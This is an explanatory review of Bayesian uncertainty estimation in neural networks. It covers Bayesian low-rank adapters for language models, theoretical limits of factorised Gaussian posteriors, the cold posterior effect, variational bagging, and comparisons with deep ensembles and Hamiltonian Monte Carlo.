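| BLoB | 91.7% | 0.030 | 0.258 | 77.1% | 0.108 |
| TFB | 91.1% | 0.065 | 0.578 | 76.1% | 0.199 |
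| ScalaBL | 92.2% | 0.036 | 0.264 | 76.1% | 0.125 |

Accuracy hardly changed, except that Laplace-LoRA lost more than three percentage points on ARC. BLoB and ScalaBL corrected most of the ordinary adapter's overconfidence on ARC and about half of it on Winogrande. Temperature scaling, a non-Bayesian method, did about as well on ARC. It did slightly worse than BLoB on Winogrande, even though it had 30,164 validation questions, 47 times the number in the training set. Four of the five researchers who ran this comparison also developed ScalaBL, but BLoB did at least as well in most of these columns.

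The strangest result is Laplace-LoRA's calibration error of 0.429 on ARC. The model answers 87.9% of questions correctly, so overconfidence can account for at most 0.121 of that error, and most of it must be underconfidence. The error grew with model size, from 0.057 at 0.6 billion parameters to 0.457 at 14 billion. On the smallest model, Laplace-LoRA was better calibrated than temperature scaling, which had an error of 0.084. Samplawski and colleagues copied each method's settings from its original code, so a prior that suited older models may have been far too wide for the larger Qwen3 models. They also report that the method's memory use grows quickly with model size. These calibration results make the Laplace approximation look less reliable for adapters than for the image classifiers in *Laplace Redux*, at least without careful tuning.

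ARC is a weak test of fine-tuning, because the 8-billion-parameter model already scored 91.2% before fine-tuning. Samplawski and colleagues therefore added tasks where fine-tuning could help more, such as matching a plotted curve to its equation, on which it raised accuracy from 67.3% to 96.6%. They also used this task to test active learning, which repeatedly selects the ten unlabelled examples expected to improve the model most. The Bayesian methods selected examples on which their sampled networks gave different predictions. All except Laplace-LoRA reached a better log-loss than the ordinary adapter, and ScalaBL did especially well.

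Another experiment added heavy noise to medical scans. The ordinary adapter still assigned high confidence to its wrong answers, while the Bayesian versions assigned noticeably lower confidence to theirs. Temperature scaling was again competitive.

The Bayesian methods' advantage over an ordinary adapter shrinks as the training set grows. With 10,234 Winogrande examples instead of 160, the ordinary adapter's calibration error fell from 0.264 to 0.053 and BLoB's from 0.126 to 0.035. A posterior over the adapter should behave this way. With plenty of data, the Bayesian methods may not be worth ten runs of the model per prediction.

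### The frozen base weights

All these methods treat W₀ as known exactly. The predictive distribution averages over adapters Δ, but every sampled model has the same base weights:

p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, W₀, Δ) p(Δ | D) dΔ

The law of total variance identifies what is missing. If the base weights were uncertain too, the variance of a numerical prediction would be

average over W₀ of the variance given W₀ + variance over W₀ of the mean given W₀

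Adapter methods estimate the variance in the first term for a single W₀ and leave out the second term. That term covers uncertainty about what the model learned in pre-training, including most of its factual knowledge. For example, suppose the base model has learned a wrong date for a treaty and is then fine-tuned on grammar questions. The sampled adapters differ in how they handle grammar, but they will probably all give the same wrong date. The estimated epistemic uncertainty about the date is then low, and more fine-tuning data of the same kind would lower it further.

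The adapter's own Gaussian is also restricted. In BLoB, every random change to a weight matrix passes through B, so at rank 8 these changes can alter the matrix's output in at most eight of 4,096 directions. *Training-Free Bayesianization for Low-Rank Adapters of Large Language Models* describes the corresponding distribution over the full weights as degenerate, meaning its variance is exactly zero in most directions. Samplawski and colleagues attached adapters only to the output layer and to two of the matrices in each attention layer, which relates words to one another, so the feed-forward layers, which hold most of the weights in a typical language model, had no uncertainty of their own.

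The argument that pre-trained models are already well calibrated is only a partial answer to this objection. Calibration is an average over many questions, so a model can have accurate confidence overall and still be certain of particular wrong answers. Sampling adapters cannot reveal those errors unless the fine-tuning data happen to cover them.

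## Does treating weights as independent make a network report too little uncertainty or too much?

Odgers and colleagues proved that in linear regression, treating weights as independent makes predictions too uncertain, on average, for inputs like the training data. The usual answer is that it makes a network report too little uncertainty, because a factorised Gaussian is narrower than the posterior it approximates. Odgers and colleagues accept this for the weights, but their result shows that it can be wrong for the predictions.

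### Why the fit is narrow

Variational inference minimises a KL divergence that is averaged over weights drawn from the approximation q. This heavily penalises q for giving high probability to weights that are very unlikely under the posterior, but doesn't directly penalise it for leaving out plausible ones. So if the posterior is long and tilted, the best factorised Gaussian is a small one that fits inside it.

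When the posterior is Gaussian, the best factorised Gaussian has the correct mean, and its variance for weight p is exactly 1/Λₚₚ, where Λ is the posterior's precision matrix (the inverse of its covariance matrix). This is the variance the weight would have if all the other weights were known, so it can't exceed the true variance, which also includes uncertainty about the others.

We can return to the linear model that illustrated VIKING, y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, with a prior precision of 1 for each weight and every training input on the diagonal x₁ = x₂. If the data add a precision of 99 in that direction, the posterior variance is 1/(1 + 99) = 0.01 along the diagonal and 1 perpendicular to it, where only the prior applies. Each weight has a true variance of 0.505, the average of the two. The factorised Gaussian gives each weight a variance of 0.0198, which makes the standard deviation 0.14 instead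 of 0.71.

### Too wide where the data are

A prediction depends on a combination of weights, and some combinations are much better known than others. Odgers and colleagues express the factorised variance dₚ of weight p as a weighted harmonic mean:

1/dₚ = Σ_q wₚ_q / δ_q

Here δ_q is the posterior's variance along its q-th principal direction, and wₚ_q is the share of weight p's axis that lies in that direction, with the shares adding up to one. With two weights, each axis is at 45° to the diagonal, so 1/d = ½ × 100 + ½ × 1 = 50.5 and d = 0.0198. With 1,024 weights and data along a single diagonal, only 1/1,024 of each axis lies in the data direction, so 1/d = (100 + 1,023)/1,024 = 1.097 and d = 0.91.

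The table gives the predictive variance, without noise, for inputs of length 1.

| Input direction | Exact posterior | Factorised, 2 weights | Factorised, 1,024 weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Along the data | 0.01 | 0.0198 | 0.91 |
| Across the data | 1 | 0.0198 | 0.91 |

With two weights, the factorised variance is twice the exact value for inputs in the direction of the training data and about a fiftieth of the exact value for inputs perpendicular to it. With 1,024 weights, the variance in the direction of the data is 91 times the exact value. The standard deviation there should fall from 1 to 0.1 but falls only to 0.95. As the number of weights grows further, the predictive variance approaches its prior value for every input.

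The general theorem covers any arrangement of training inputs, provided that the prior has the same variance in every direction. For N examples, P weights, a noise variance σ² and a prior precision α, the average predictive variance over the training inputs is

(σ²/N) × (P − α × total variance of the weights)

The same formula gives the average predictive variance for the exact posterior and the factorised Gaussian. It subtracts the total variance of the weights, which is never larger for the factorised Gaussian than for the exact posterior, so the factorised Gaussian's average predictive variance is never smaller. In the example with two weights, the bracket is 2 − 1.01 = 0.99 for the exact posterior and 2 − 0.04 = 1.96 for the factorised Gaussian.

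The formula also limits the average variance from weight uncertainty to at most σ²P/N, where P is the number of weights and N the number of training examples. With 100 weights and 10,000 examples, weight uncertainty therefore adds at most 1% to the noise variance on average. Deep networks often have more weights than examples, which makes the limit too loose to be useful. In the example with 1,024 weights and 100 training examples, the exact posterior would add 1% to the noise variance, while the factorised Gaussian would add 90%.

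### From linear models towards deep networks

Odgers and colleagues next fitted the curve sin(x)/x with a weighted sum of fixed bell-shaped functions. This model is still linear in its weights, so they could compute both posteriors exactly. The exact posterior gave nearly the same predictions with 16 functions as with 1,024. The factorised Gaussian matched it well with 16 functions but greatly overstated the uncertainty with 1,024.

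They repeated the comparison on real regression data from the UCI repository, using 500 functions, and looked for the scaling factor on the factorised variances that made the predictions best match the exact ones, by several measures. On every dataset, the best factor for training inputs and similar test inputs was below 1. Test inputs from beyond one end of a chosen feature's range always needed a larger factor, often above 1.

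Odgers and colleagues have much more limited evidence from neural networks, which they call preliminary. They trained two networks with IVON on a sine curve, one with 16 units per layer and one with 512. Both fitted the data reasonably well, but the larger network had substantially wider uncertainty ranges. The researchers did not compute the exact posterior for either network, so some of the extra width may come from the larger model rather than the approximation.

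The linear result applies almost directly to the diagonal Laplace approximation with linearised predictions, because this method also inverts the diagonal of a precision matrix and treats the network as linear in its weights. For regression, the theorem therefore implies that the diagonal version overstates uncertainty on average at the training inputs, compared with a Laplace approximation that keeps the full Gauss–Newton matrix. Variational training is harder to analyse because it also moves the means and changes the features. It may have a similar effect, because the loss of a deep network is typically steep in a few directions and nearly flat in the rest, much like the example with 1,024 weights.

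### Between two clusters of data

Treating weights as independent can make a network report too little uncertainty in gaps in the data. A model trained on two separate clusters should be less certain between them than at either one. *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks* (Foong, Burt and colleagues, 2019) proves that a factorised Gaussian often can't express this added uncertainty in a network with one hidden layer.

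Their theorem concerns a fully connected ReLU network. Let p and q be two inputs, and let r lie on the straight line between them. The variance of the output at r is at most the sum of the variances at p and q if either of these conditions holds:

- The line passes through the origin, and r is closer to the origin than p and q are.
- The line crosses, at right angles, a plane on which one input coordinate is zero, and r is closer to that plane than p and q are.

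Researchers usually shift their data so that the average input is at the origin, so clusters often lie on opposite sides of it. If the standard deviation is 0.1 at both clusters, it can't exceed 0.14 at the points between them that the theorem covers. Changing the prior or the training method can't raise this limit, because it holds for every factorised Gaussian.

The proof starts from the output layer. If the hidden layer's weights are fixed, the variance of the output is

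Σᵢ Var(wᵢ) hᵢ(x)² + Var(b)

where hᵢ(x) is the output of hidden unit i, wᵢ is its outgoing weight and b is a constant added at the end. For a ReLU unit, hᵢ(x)² never curves downwards, and neither does a sum of such terms, so it can't rise to a peak between two low points. Correlated weights would add covariance terms, some of them negative, which could cancel the variance at the clusters but not between them. Uncertainty in the hidden layer's weights adds another part that can curve downwards, which is why the limit is the sum of the two variances and not the larger one. Monte Carlo dropout has no such part if it leaves the inputs on. Its variance along any line is therefore at most the larger of the variances at the two ends.

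A second hidden layer removes these limits. Foong and colleagues proved that a sufficiently wide network with two hidden layers and a factorised Gaussian can approximate any continuous mean and any continuous, non-negative variance over a bounded region. In their construction, the last hidden layer has two units. One outputs the desired mean, and the other outputs the desired standard deviation and has an outgoing weight with mean 0 and variance 1.

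But training doesn't find such solutions. Foong and colleagues compared the standard deviations from variational training with those of an infinitely wide network, for which exact inference is possible. At 300 points along a line through two clusters of data, the factorised Gaussian was often about ten times too confident between the clusters and somewhat underconfident at them. Adding layers did not help. When training started from a network that already had the right mean and variance, it removed the extra uncertainty between the clusters, so the objective is at least part of the cause. These errors match the linear theory, which predicts too much uncertainty at the data and too little elsewhere.

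The practical drawback was clear in a test of active learning on measurements from a ship's propulsion system. Each model started with five random examples and gained 50 more, one at a time, each chosen for having the highest predictive variance. The table shows the errors on test data, scaled so that always predicting the average gives an error of about 1.

| Method | One hidden layer, chosen examples | One hidden layer, random examples | Four hidden layers, chosen examples | Four hidden layers, random examples |
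|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact inference, infinite width | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.16 |
| Factorised Gaussian | 0.94 | 0.15 | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.69 | 0.22 | 0.45 | 0.47 |

With one hidden layer, choosing examples by the factorised Gaussian's uncertainty was far worse than choosing at random. The method selected no examples from the clusters nearest the origin and too many from some of the furthest. With four layers, it did about as well as random selection, while exact inference reduced the error by more than a factor of three.

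### Wide networks that ignore the data

Coker, Bruinsma and colleagues (2022), in *Wide Mean-Field Bayesian Neural Networks Ignore the Data*, proved that as a network gets wider, the means and variances of the best factorised Gaussian's predictions approach those of the prior, as if there had been no training data. The theorem covers fully connected networks of any depth with constant Gaussian noise and a standard normal prior. The activation function must be odd, so that φ(−a) = −φ(a), as with tanh. Exact inference in the same networks fits the data at any width.

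The proof relies on a bound on the KL penalty. The best q must have an ELBO at least as high as the prior's, and the prior's KL penalty is zero. The fit to a fixed dataset can improve by only a limited amount, so the best q's penalty stays below a constant that doesn't depend on the width. The penalty includes half the sum of the squared means, so this bound also limits how far the means can move from zero in total.

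With one hidden layer of M units, the average output is

(1/√M) Σᵢ E[wᵢ] E[hᵢ(x)]

plus any constant term. The averages separate because the weights are independent. With an odd activation function, E[hᵢ(x)] is zero unless the unit's incoming weights have non-zero means, so both layers draw on the same budget. Coker and colleagues show that the average output can differ from the prior's by at most

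⅔ √((1 + ‖x‖²/D)/M) × KL

where D is the number of inputs. With a KL penalty of 10 nats and ‖x‖²/D = 1, the limit is 0.94 for 100 units and 0.094 for 10,000. The exact posterior isn't restricted in this way, because it can correlate each unit's incoming and outgoing weights. The average of their product is then non-zero even if every mean is zero, and many tiny correlations add up to a good fit.

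In an experiment with two training values, −1 and +1, networks with more than 1,000 units predicted within about 0.01 of the prior mean of zero. The error also grew with width on two real datasets, including one on the strength of concrete. However, the guarantee is too loose for ordinary networks, because for one hidden layer it requires the width to grow faster than the square of the number of examples.

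The popular ReLU function isn't odd, and Coker and colleagues constructed a dataset on which a ReLU network does not return to the prior. But in their other ReLU experiments, wider networks also tended to fit the data less well, though it was unclear whether they were approaching the prior.

### When the weights widen and the predictions narrow

Predictions can become narrower as the distributions over the weights become wider, contrary to what the linear theory and the width theorem suggest. *Hidden Axis of Uncertainty* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2026) found this in networks that predict the properties of molecules. An ordinary graph network, which processes atoms and the bonds between them, computed 64 features. Only the output layer had a factorised Gaussian, trained with Bayes by Backprop. As the training set grew from 1% to 20% of the available data, the average standard deviation of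 the output weights rose from 0.05 to 0.11, while the predictive uncertainty and the error both fell. Five other molecular datasets showed the same pattern.

The predictive variance in this model is approximately Σ zᵢ²σᵢ², where zᵢ is a feature and σᵢ is the standard deviation of its weight. If two features both equal 1 and their weights both have a standard deviation of 0.05, the variance is 0.005. If training changes the features to 1 and 0.05 and the standard deviations to 0.02 and 0.2, the average standard deviation rises to 0.11 but the variance falls to 0.0005. The prediction then depends mostly on the weight with the smaller standard deviation, and the KL penalty pulls the other weight's distribution back towards the wide prior.

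Choi and colleagues tested this explanation by adding penalties that disrupted the match between features and weights. The penalties raised predictive uncertainty, but they also made the predictions less accurate, so the test doesn't completely isolate the mechanism.

This finding is also a reason to be cautious about applying the linear result to deep networks. A factorised Gaussian does badly in the worked example because the data lie along a diagonal. If the data lay along one axis, it would match the posterior exactly. Linear regression has to use the inputs as given, but a deep network can learn features that suit independent weights. The wide ranges of the larger IVON network suggest that training doesn't always produce such features.

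### The cold posterior effect

Researchers had worked around excess uncertainty for years before anyone proved that a factorised Gaussian could cause it. They sharpened the posterior with a temperature T:

p_T(w | D) ∝ [p(D | w) p(w)]^(1/T)

Bayes' rule corresponds to a temperature of T = 1. At T = 0.1, each example counts as if it had occurred ten times, and the prior becomes sharper too. If the prior and likelihood are right and the inference is exact, no other temperature should do better on average than T = 1.

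In *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020) found that lower temperatures improved predictions, and named this the cold posterior effect. For an image classifier on CIFAR-10, accuracy and log-loss both improved markedly below T = 0.1, and even T = 0.0001 gave better results than T = 1. For a classifier of film reviews, temperatures of about 0.01 to 0.2 worked best. At T = 1, both models predicted worse than a single network trained in the ordinary way. Wenzel and colleagues also listed earlier variational papers that had multiplied the KL penalty by factors between 1/2 and 1/100,000, which has a similar sharpening effect.

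The assumption of independent weights can't fully explain the effect, because Wenzel and colleagues still saw it when they sampled from the posterior without that assumption. They suspected the prior. Networks drawn from their standard normal prior assigned nearly all images to the same few classes, but changing the prior's variance did not remove the effect.

*A statistical theory of cold posteriors in deep neural networks* (Aitchison, 2020) attributes the cold posterior effect to the likelihood instead. The creators of benchmark datasets select their images carefully. If an image is included only when several people agree on its label, that label is stronger evidence than a single opinion, so it is correct to count it more than once. *Cold Posteriors through PAC-Bayes* (2022) notes that this selection can explain only part of the effect.

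A third explanation is data augmentation, which means training on flipped and shifted copies of each image. The usual likelihood doesn't account for these copies. *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (2021) reports that the effect disappeared without augmentation, and that on the film reviews T = 1 beat an ensemble of 50 networks. But *Disentangling the Roles of Curation, Data-Augmentation and the Prior* (2021) describes experiments in which selection, augmentation and a poor prior each produced the effect alone. The effect therefore probably has more than one cause. *On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2024) argues that it always implies underfitting, whatever its cause.

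Odgers and colleagues give another reason why a lower temperature can improve predictions, and it applies even when the model is correct. In their linear example, the prior and likelihood are correct and there is no data augmentation, but the factorised Gaussian makes the variances too large. Lowering the temperature improves predictions by shrinking these variances. With 1,024 weights, predictions at T = 1 were far worse than those from a model with no weight uncertainty.

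The newest comparison, *Prior Choice and the Cold Posterior Effect in Practical Bayesian Neural Networks* (Cheng, Odgers and Fortuin, 2026), supports this explanation. It covers image classifiers trained without augmentation, using several inference methods, four prior shapes and temperatures from 1 down to one ten-millionth. The shape of the prior made little difference. The cold posterior effect was pronounced for the factorised variational methods (Bayes by Backprop and IVON), varied for a diagonal Laplace approximation, and was weak for methods that represent the posterior with a small set of separate networks.

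Cheng and colleagues kept the priors' other settings fixed, so we can conclude little from their result about the prior's width. A few separate networks sit near peaks of the posterior at any temperature, so cooling may change them little even if they are no closer to the exact posterior.

### Why one temperature can't correct both errors

In the linear model, lowering the temperature leaves the mean unchanged and multiplies every predictive variance by T. In the worked example, no single temperature corrects the variance both along and across the data. With two weights, T = 0.505 gives the correct variance along the data, 0.01, but also reduces the variance across the data to 0.01, which is 100 times too small, compared with 50 times at T = 1. Correcting the variance across the data would take T = 50.5. With 1,024 weights, T = 0.011 corrects the variance along the data but makes the variance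 across it, which was nearly right at T = 1, far too small.

Odgers and colleagues proved that this conflict is general. The ratio of the factorised predictive variance to the exact one, averaged over the principal directions of the exact posterior, is always 1. In an example with two weights, the ratios are 1.98 and 0.02. A factorised Gaussian that is too wide in one direction must therefore be too narrow in another, and multiplying all the variances by the same T does not change this imbalance.

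Cheng and colleagues recommend tuning the temperature on held-out data before working on the prior. Held-out data usually resemble the training data, so tuning on them will tend to give a low temperature. The resulting model may look well calibrated in tests but be more overconfident on unfamiliar inputs than it was before tuning.

### Restoring the correlations

A better remedy would change the shape of the distribution as well as its size. Fan, Ohn and colleagues (2025) do this in *Variational bagging* while keeping the factorised Gaussian. They repeatedly resample the dataset with replacement, fit a factorised Gaussian over the weights to each new dataset, and average the resulting distributions. Each fit treats the weights as independent, but the means differ between fits. If the data make two weights rise and fall together, their means do the same from fit to fit, so the average recovers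 the correlation.

Fan and colleagues proved that, for a correct model with plenty of data, the covariance of the average approaches the sum of the factorised covariance and the exact one. The correlations between weights come entirely from the exact part. The variances are too large, so the method reports too much uncertainty. Fan and colleagues describe them as doubled and suggest halving them, but this is exact only for uncorrelated weights. In their example, two quantities have a correlation of 0.5, and the factorised variance is 75% of the true variance. The sum is then 1.75 times the true variance, and halving it gives 0.875 times the true variance.

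Fan and colleagues also tested small neural networks on artificial data whose errors were not Gaussian. The 95% ranges from ordinary variational training contained 92.9% to 93.8% of the values, and those from bagging contained 94.6% to 95.7%. The improvement is consistent but small, and they measured coverage on the original data rather than on new examples. Bagging also multiplies the training time by the number of fits, unless they run in parallel. Fan and colleagues used ten fits in these experiments and found that five were often enough, although closely matching the exact posterior in a two-dimensional example took about 30.

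The theorem assumes that the data determine every weight, which is rarely true of a large network. In the worked example with two weights, every resampled dataset lies along the same diagonal, so the centres of the fits vary only in that direction. Bagging would raise the variance along the diagonal from 0.0198 to about 0.03, three times the exact value, and leave the variance perpendicular to it far too small.

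VIKING's two widths suit that case, and Odgers and colleagues suggest that avoiding excess variance near the data may explain its good results. However, VIKING uses a single width for all the directions that the data determine, which fits poorly if the data determine some directions much more precisely than others.

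## How close do these methods come to the exact posterior, and how do they compare with ensembles?

In linear regression with Gaussian noise and a Gaussian prior, the exact posterior is Gaussian. A deep network's posterior has many peaks, and a single Gaussian describes at most the region around one of them.

### Why there are many peaks

Many of the peaks are copies of one another. Swapping two hidden units in the same layer, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, leaves the network's function unchanged. The usual priors treat all units in a layer alike, so the swapped network also has the same posterior density. A layer of 50 units has about 3 × 10⁶⁴ orderings. Rescaling a ReLU unit's weights, as in the VIKING example, also leaves the function unchanged, which stretches each peak into a curved ridge.

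A Gaussian wide enough to cover two equivalent copies of a network would fit the posterior badly, because the networks between them may compute a different function. For example, a network with two ReLU units, whose incoming weights are 1 and −1 and whose outgoing weights are both 1, outputs |x|. Swapping the units gives incoming weights of −1 and 1 and the same output. Halfway between these two networks, both incoming weights are zero, so the output is zero for every x.

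Missing a peak does harm only if its predictions differ, so missing the copies does none. Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019), in *Deep Ensembles*, looked for peaks with different predictions by training image classifiers repeatedly from different random starts. The resulting networks gave different answers on many test images, so they were not just copies with their units reordered. Their weight vectors were also almost at right angles to each other, though reordering the units could have the same effect. Networks saved at different points in a single training run were much more alike.

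Fort and colleagues then sampled networks near one trained network and measured how much their predictions differed on photographs of house numbers, which were unlike the training data. The divergence was 0.384 for separately trained networks, 0.087 for networks drawn from a Gaussian with five correlated directions, and 0.034 for those drawn from a Gaussian with independent weights. They fitted these Gaussians to the path of the weights during training, much as SWAG does, so the figures don't necessarily apply to Gaussians from variational training or the Laplace approximation.

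### Deep ensembles

Training several networks separately is also a simple way to estimate uncertainty. In *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) recommend five networks. Each starts from different random weights and trains on the whole dataset in a different random order. For regression, each network outputs a mean and a variance and is trained to minimize the negative log-likelihood.

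Earlier ensembles often gave each member a different random resample of the data. A resample of the same size contains only about 63% of the distinct examples, and Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that this made their networks worse. Random starts and shuffling made the members different enough. Their recipe optionally includes adversarial training, which adds copies of the inputs shifted slightly in the direction that raises the loss. This helped on some datasets, but Fort and colleagues left it out.

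For classification, the ensemble averages the members' probabilities. For regression, the prediction is an equal mixture of M Gaussians, which Lakshminarayanan and colleagues replace with one Gaussian that has the same mean and variance:

μ* = (1/M) Σ μₘ

σ*² = (1/M) Σ (σₘ² + μₘ²) − μ*²

The second formula is the law of total variance, so σ*² includes both the average noise and the members' disagreement. But the merged Gaussian loses the shape of that disagreement. Suppose two members predict N(2, 0.25) and two predict N(8, 0.25). The merged prediction is N(5, 9.25), which puts 26% of its probability between 4 and 6. The mixture puts only 0.003% there, because every member gives that range very little probability. The merged Gaussian also doesn't separate disagreement from noise. Four members that all predicted N(5, 9.25) would give the same merged result, although their predictions would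 be identical and all the variance would be noise. Keeping the separate means and variances avoids both problems and requires almost no extra computation or storage.

Five-member ensembles had a better negative log-likelihood than Monte Carlo dropout on eight of ten regression datasets, though some differences were within the margin of error. The ensembles' average predictions were slightly less accurate on eight of the ten. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of combining networks, because the ensemble's members predicted a variance for each input, while the dropout results came from Gal and Ghahramani's original method, which used a constant noise variance.

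Lakshminarayanan and colleagues tested ensembles on ImageNet, varying only the number of networks. One network had an error rate of 22.2% and a log-loss of 0.959. Five had 19.1% and 0.809, and ten had 18.7% and 0.789, so the first five provided most of the benefit. Five networks take five times the computation and storage of one, although they can train in parallel.

### Sampling the posterior itself

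*What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* measured how close an ensemble or a Gaussian is to the exact posterior, which none of these results did. It used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which draws samples from the posterior instead of fitting a simpler distribution to it. The method treats the weights as the position of a particle on a surface that is low where the posterior density is high. It gives the particle a random push, simulates its motion in many tiny steps, and then accepts or rejects the end point by a rule that corrects for simulation errors. With enough repetitions, the accepted points follow the exact posterior.

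The main image network had 20 layers and trained on 40,960 CIFAR-10 photographs. Each sample took 70,248 steps, and every step needed a gradient over the full training set. The researchers ran three chains of 290 samples each, discarding 50 per chain as warm-up, which took about 61 million passes through the data. They used 512 of Google's TPU processors and don't suggest using the method in practice. They also sampled a text classifier for film reviews and small regression networks with 50 hidden units.

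Even this reference is imperfect, because the chains had not mixed fully in the space of weights. Their predictions were similar, though. On CIFAR-10, 91% of the predicted probabilities showed little sign of poor mixing under a standard test that compares the variation between chains with the variation within them.

The table compares methods that need less computation with the reference. Agreement is the share of test images on which a method and the reference choose the same class. Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences between their class probabilities, so it is 0 for identical predictions and at most 1. The last two methods are stochastic-gradient samplers, which add noise to ordinary training updates so that the weights move through the posterior. The corrupted images have added blur, noise and other distortions.

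| Method | Accuracy | Agreement | Total variation | Accuracy, corrupted images | Total variation, corrupted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 89.6% | 94.0% | 0.074 | 70.9% | 0.133 |
| Single network | 83.4% | 85.5% | 0.190 | 71.0% | 0.334 |
| Factorised Gaussian | 86.5% | 88.8% | 0.136 | 75.4% | 0.245 |
| Ensemble of 50 networks | 88.5% | 91.5% | 0.115 | 77.0% | 0.220 |
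| Langevin sampler (SGLD) | 89.3% | 91.5% | 0.110 | 78.8% | 0.214 |
| Cyclical sampler (SGHMC-CLR) | 89.6% | 92.7% | 0.099 | 76.4% | 0.194 |

The first row compares one chain with the other two, so 0.074 is roughly the best total variation any method could achieve. On ordinary test images, the factorised Gaussian closed about 47% of the gap between a single network and that value, and the ensemble closed about 65%. The ensemble therefore came closer to the Bayesian answer than the standard variational method did, although ensembles are usually called non-Bayesian. The comparison did not include the Laplace approximation.

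All these networks were trained without data augmentation, which probably makes the reference look better than it otherwise would. Fort and colleagues' 20-layer network reached 90% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with augmentation, about the same as the full Monte Carlo average without it, although the two networks also differed in other ways.

### Why the reference fails on corrupted images

On corrupted images, the best available approximation to the posterior was no more accurate than a single network and much less accurate than an ensemble. On the most heavily pixelated images, its accuracy was 44%, compared with 69% for the single network.

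*Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues, 2021) traces the failure to weights that the training data leave undetermined. The corner pixels of MNIST digits are always zero, so the weights attached to them have no effect on the training predictions. The posterior over these weights is therefore the same as the prior, and each sampled network has random weights there. Ordinary training with a penalty on squared weights instead pushes them to zero.

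Suppose a hidden unit has 100 such weights, each with a prior standard deviation of 0.1, and noise in a test image raises all 100 pixels to 0.5. The unit's input then changes by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.5 × 0.1 × √100 = 0.5. In a network where these weights are zero, the noise has no effect.

The same problem arises whenever some weighted sum of the inputs is always zero in training, for example when two neighbouring pixels are always equal. In the linear example, the inputs lay on the diagonal x₁ = x₂, so x₁ − x₂ was always zero, and the two-weight factorised Gaussian was far too narrow perpendicular to that diagonal. Such errors may make an approximation more robust than the distribution it approximates, which could partly explain the factorised Gaussian's 75.4% on corrupted images.

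Izmailov and colleagues also saw the failure in smaller networks. On MNIST digits with artificial fog or changed brightness, a Bayesian network with one of the priors they tried did no better than guessing, while an ensemble of ten stayed above 90% accuracy. Priors with heavier tails than a Gaussian did not solve the problem. Results improved with a prior that has a small variance in the directions where the training inputs don't vary, which suggests that the usual prior contributes more to the failure than Bayesian averaging does.

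### The 2019 benchmark

Much of the ensembles' reputation comes from *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019), which tested how uncertainty estimates hold up when the data change. It applied 16 types of corruption, at five strengths each, to CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The table gives the median over all 80 combinations. The full variational method is missing for ImageNet, where it was too difficult to train, and the benchmark did not cover the Laplace approximation.

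| Method | Log-loss, CIFAR-10 | Calibration error, CIFAR-10 | Log-loss, ImageNet | Calibration error, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 1.120 | 0.127 | 2.912 | 0.102 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.871 | 0.049 | 2.837 | 0.072 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.771 | 0.034 | 3.046 | 0.043 |
| Variational | 0.823 | 0.064 | – | – |
| Variational, last layer only | 1.158 | 0.135 | 3.504 | 0.106 |
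| Ensemble of ten | 0.653 | 0.037 | 2.446 | 0.032 |

The ensembles had the best log-loss on both datasets. Dropout's median calibration was just as good on CIFAR-10, but the ensembles were better calibrated under severe corruption. For the worst quarter of the corruptions, the calibration error was at least 0.110 for the ensembles, 0.174 for dropout and 0.180 for temperature scaling. Temperature scaling learns its correction from ordinary images, and the correction worked less well as the images changed.

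Results on easy data were a poor guide to results on other data. On MNIST, the variational method had the lowest accuracy on ordinary digits but did best on strongly rotated or shifted ones. On a dataset of 37 million online advertisements, its median log-loss was 7.479, compared with 0.788 for a single network, so its training had evidently failed.

### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Recent comparisons still favour ensembles overall, though less uniformly. *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (2026) compared methods on CIFAR-10, using an 18-layer network and five random seeds for each. Deep ensembles had the best accuracy and calibration and were best at telling familiar images from unfamiliar ones. Dropout also improved on a single network, but its calibration error rose from 0.021 on ordinary images to 0.251 under the strongest corruption, as its accuracy fell from 93.6% to 57.8%. BatchEnsemble,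 whose members share most of their weights to save memory and computation, was only marginally better calibrated than a single network, and its members hardly disagreed.

*Variational Deep Learning via Implicit Regularization* (2025) compared temperature scaling, two Laplace variants, SWAG, ensembles and a new variational method. Only the ensembles improved accuracy. But the new method gave better uncertainty estimates than the ensembles for corrupted images from every dataset, with little extra training time or memory. This result comes from the method's developers, so it needs independent confirmation.

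Results for other single-network methods vary widely. On Imagenette, a small subset of ImageNet, Fadel and colleagues report a log-loss of 0.445 for SWAG and 0.656 for IVON. *A Tale of Two Variances* (2026) warns that benchmarks with one random seed can be unreliable. Its main analysis leaves out SWAG because small training sets often produced too few saved networks to fit SWAG's Gaussian.

Ensembles are hardest to include in comparisons on the largest networks. *Large-scale Score-based Variational Posterior Inference for Bayesian Deep Neural Networks* (2026) fits a factorised Gaussian to a vision network with about 305 million parameters and compares it with dropout, a Langevin sampler and the Laplace approximation. It centres the prior on publicly available pre-trained weights because such a network is so difficult to train from scratch. An ensemble fine-tuned from these weights would not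 have independent random starts, so its members might differ much less than those of a normal deep ensemble.

### Several peaks or better accuracy?

Fort and colleagues attribute the success of ensembles to their coverage of several peaks. Gillis and Trappenberg, who still call ensembles the gold standard in 2026, agree that differences between peaks give the strongest uncertainty estimates. Another explanation is that ensembles are more accurate, which improves the log-loss regardless of the quality of the uncertainty estimates. If so, a single network with the same accuracy and some tuning might do as well. *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* (2022) is an early challenge of this kind.

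The two explanations are hard to separate, because an ensemble gains accuracy only if its members differ. For squared error, the relationship is exact:

ensemble's squared error = members' average squared error − variance of their predictions

If two ensemble members predict 9 and 11 and the true value is 10.5, their squared errors are 2.25 and 0.25, an average of 1.25. This equals the variance of their predictions, 1, plus the squared error of their average prediction of 10, which is 0.25.

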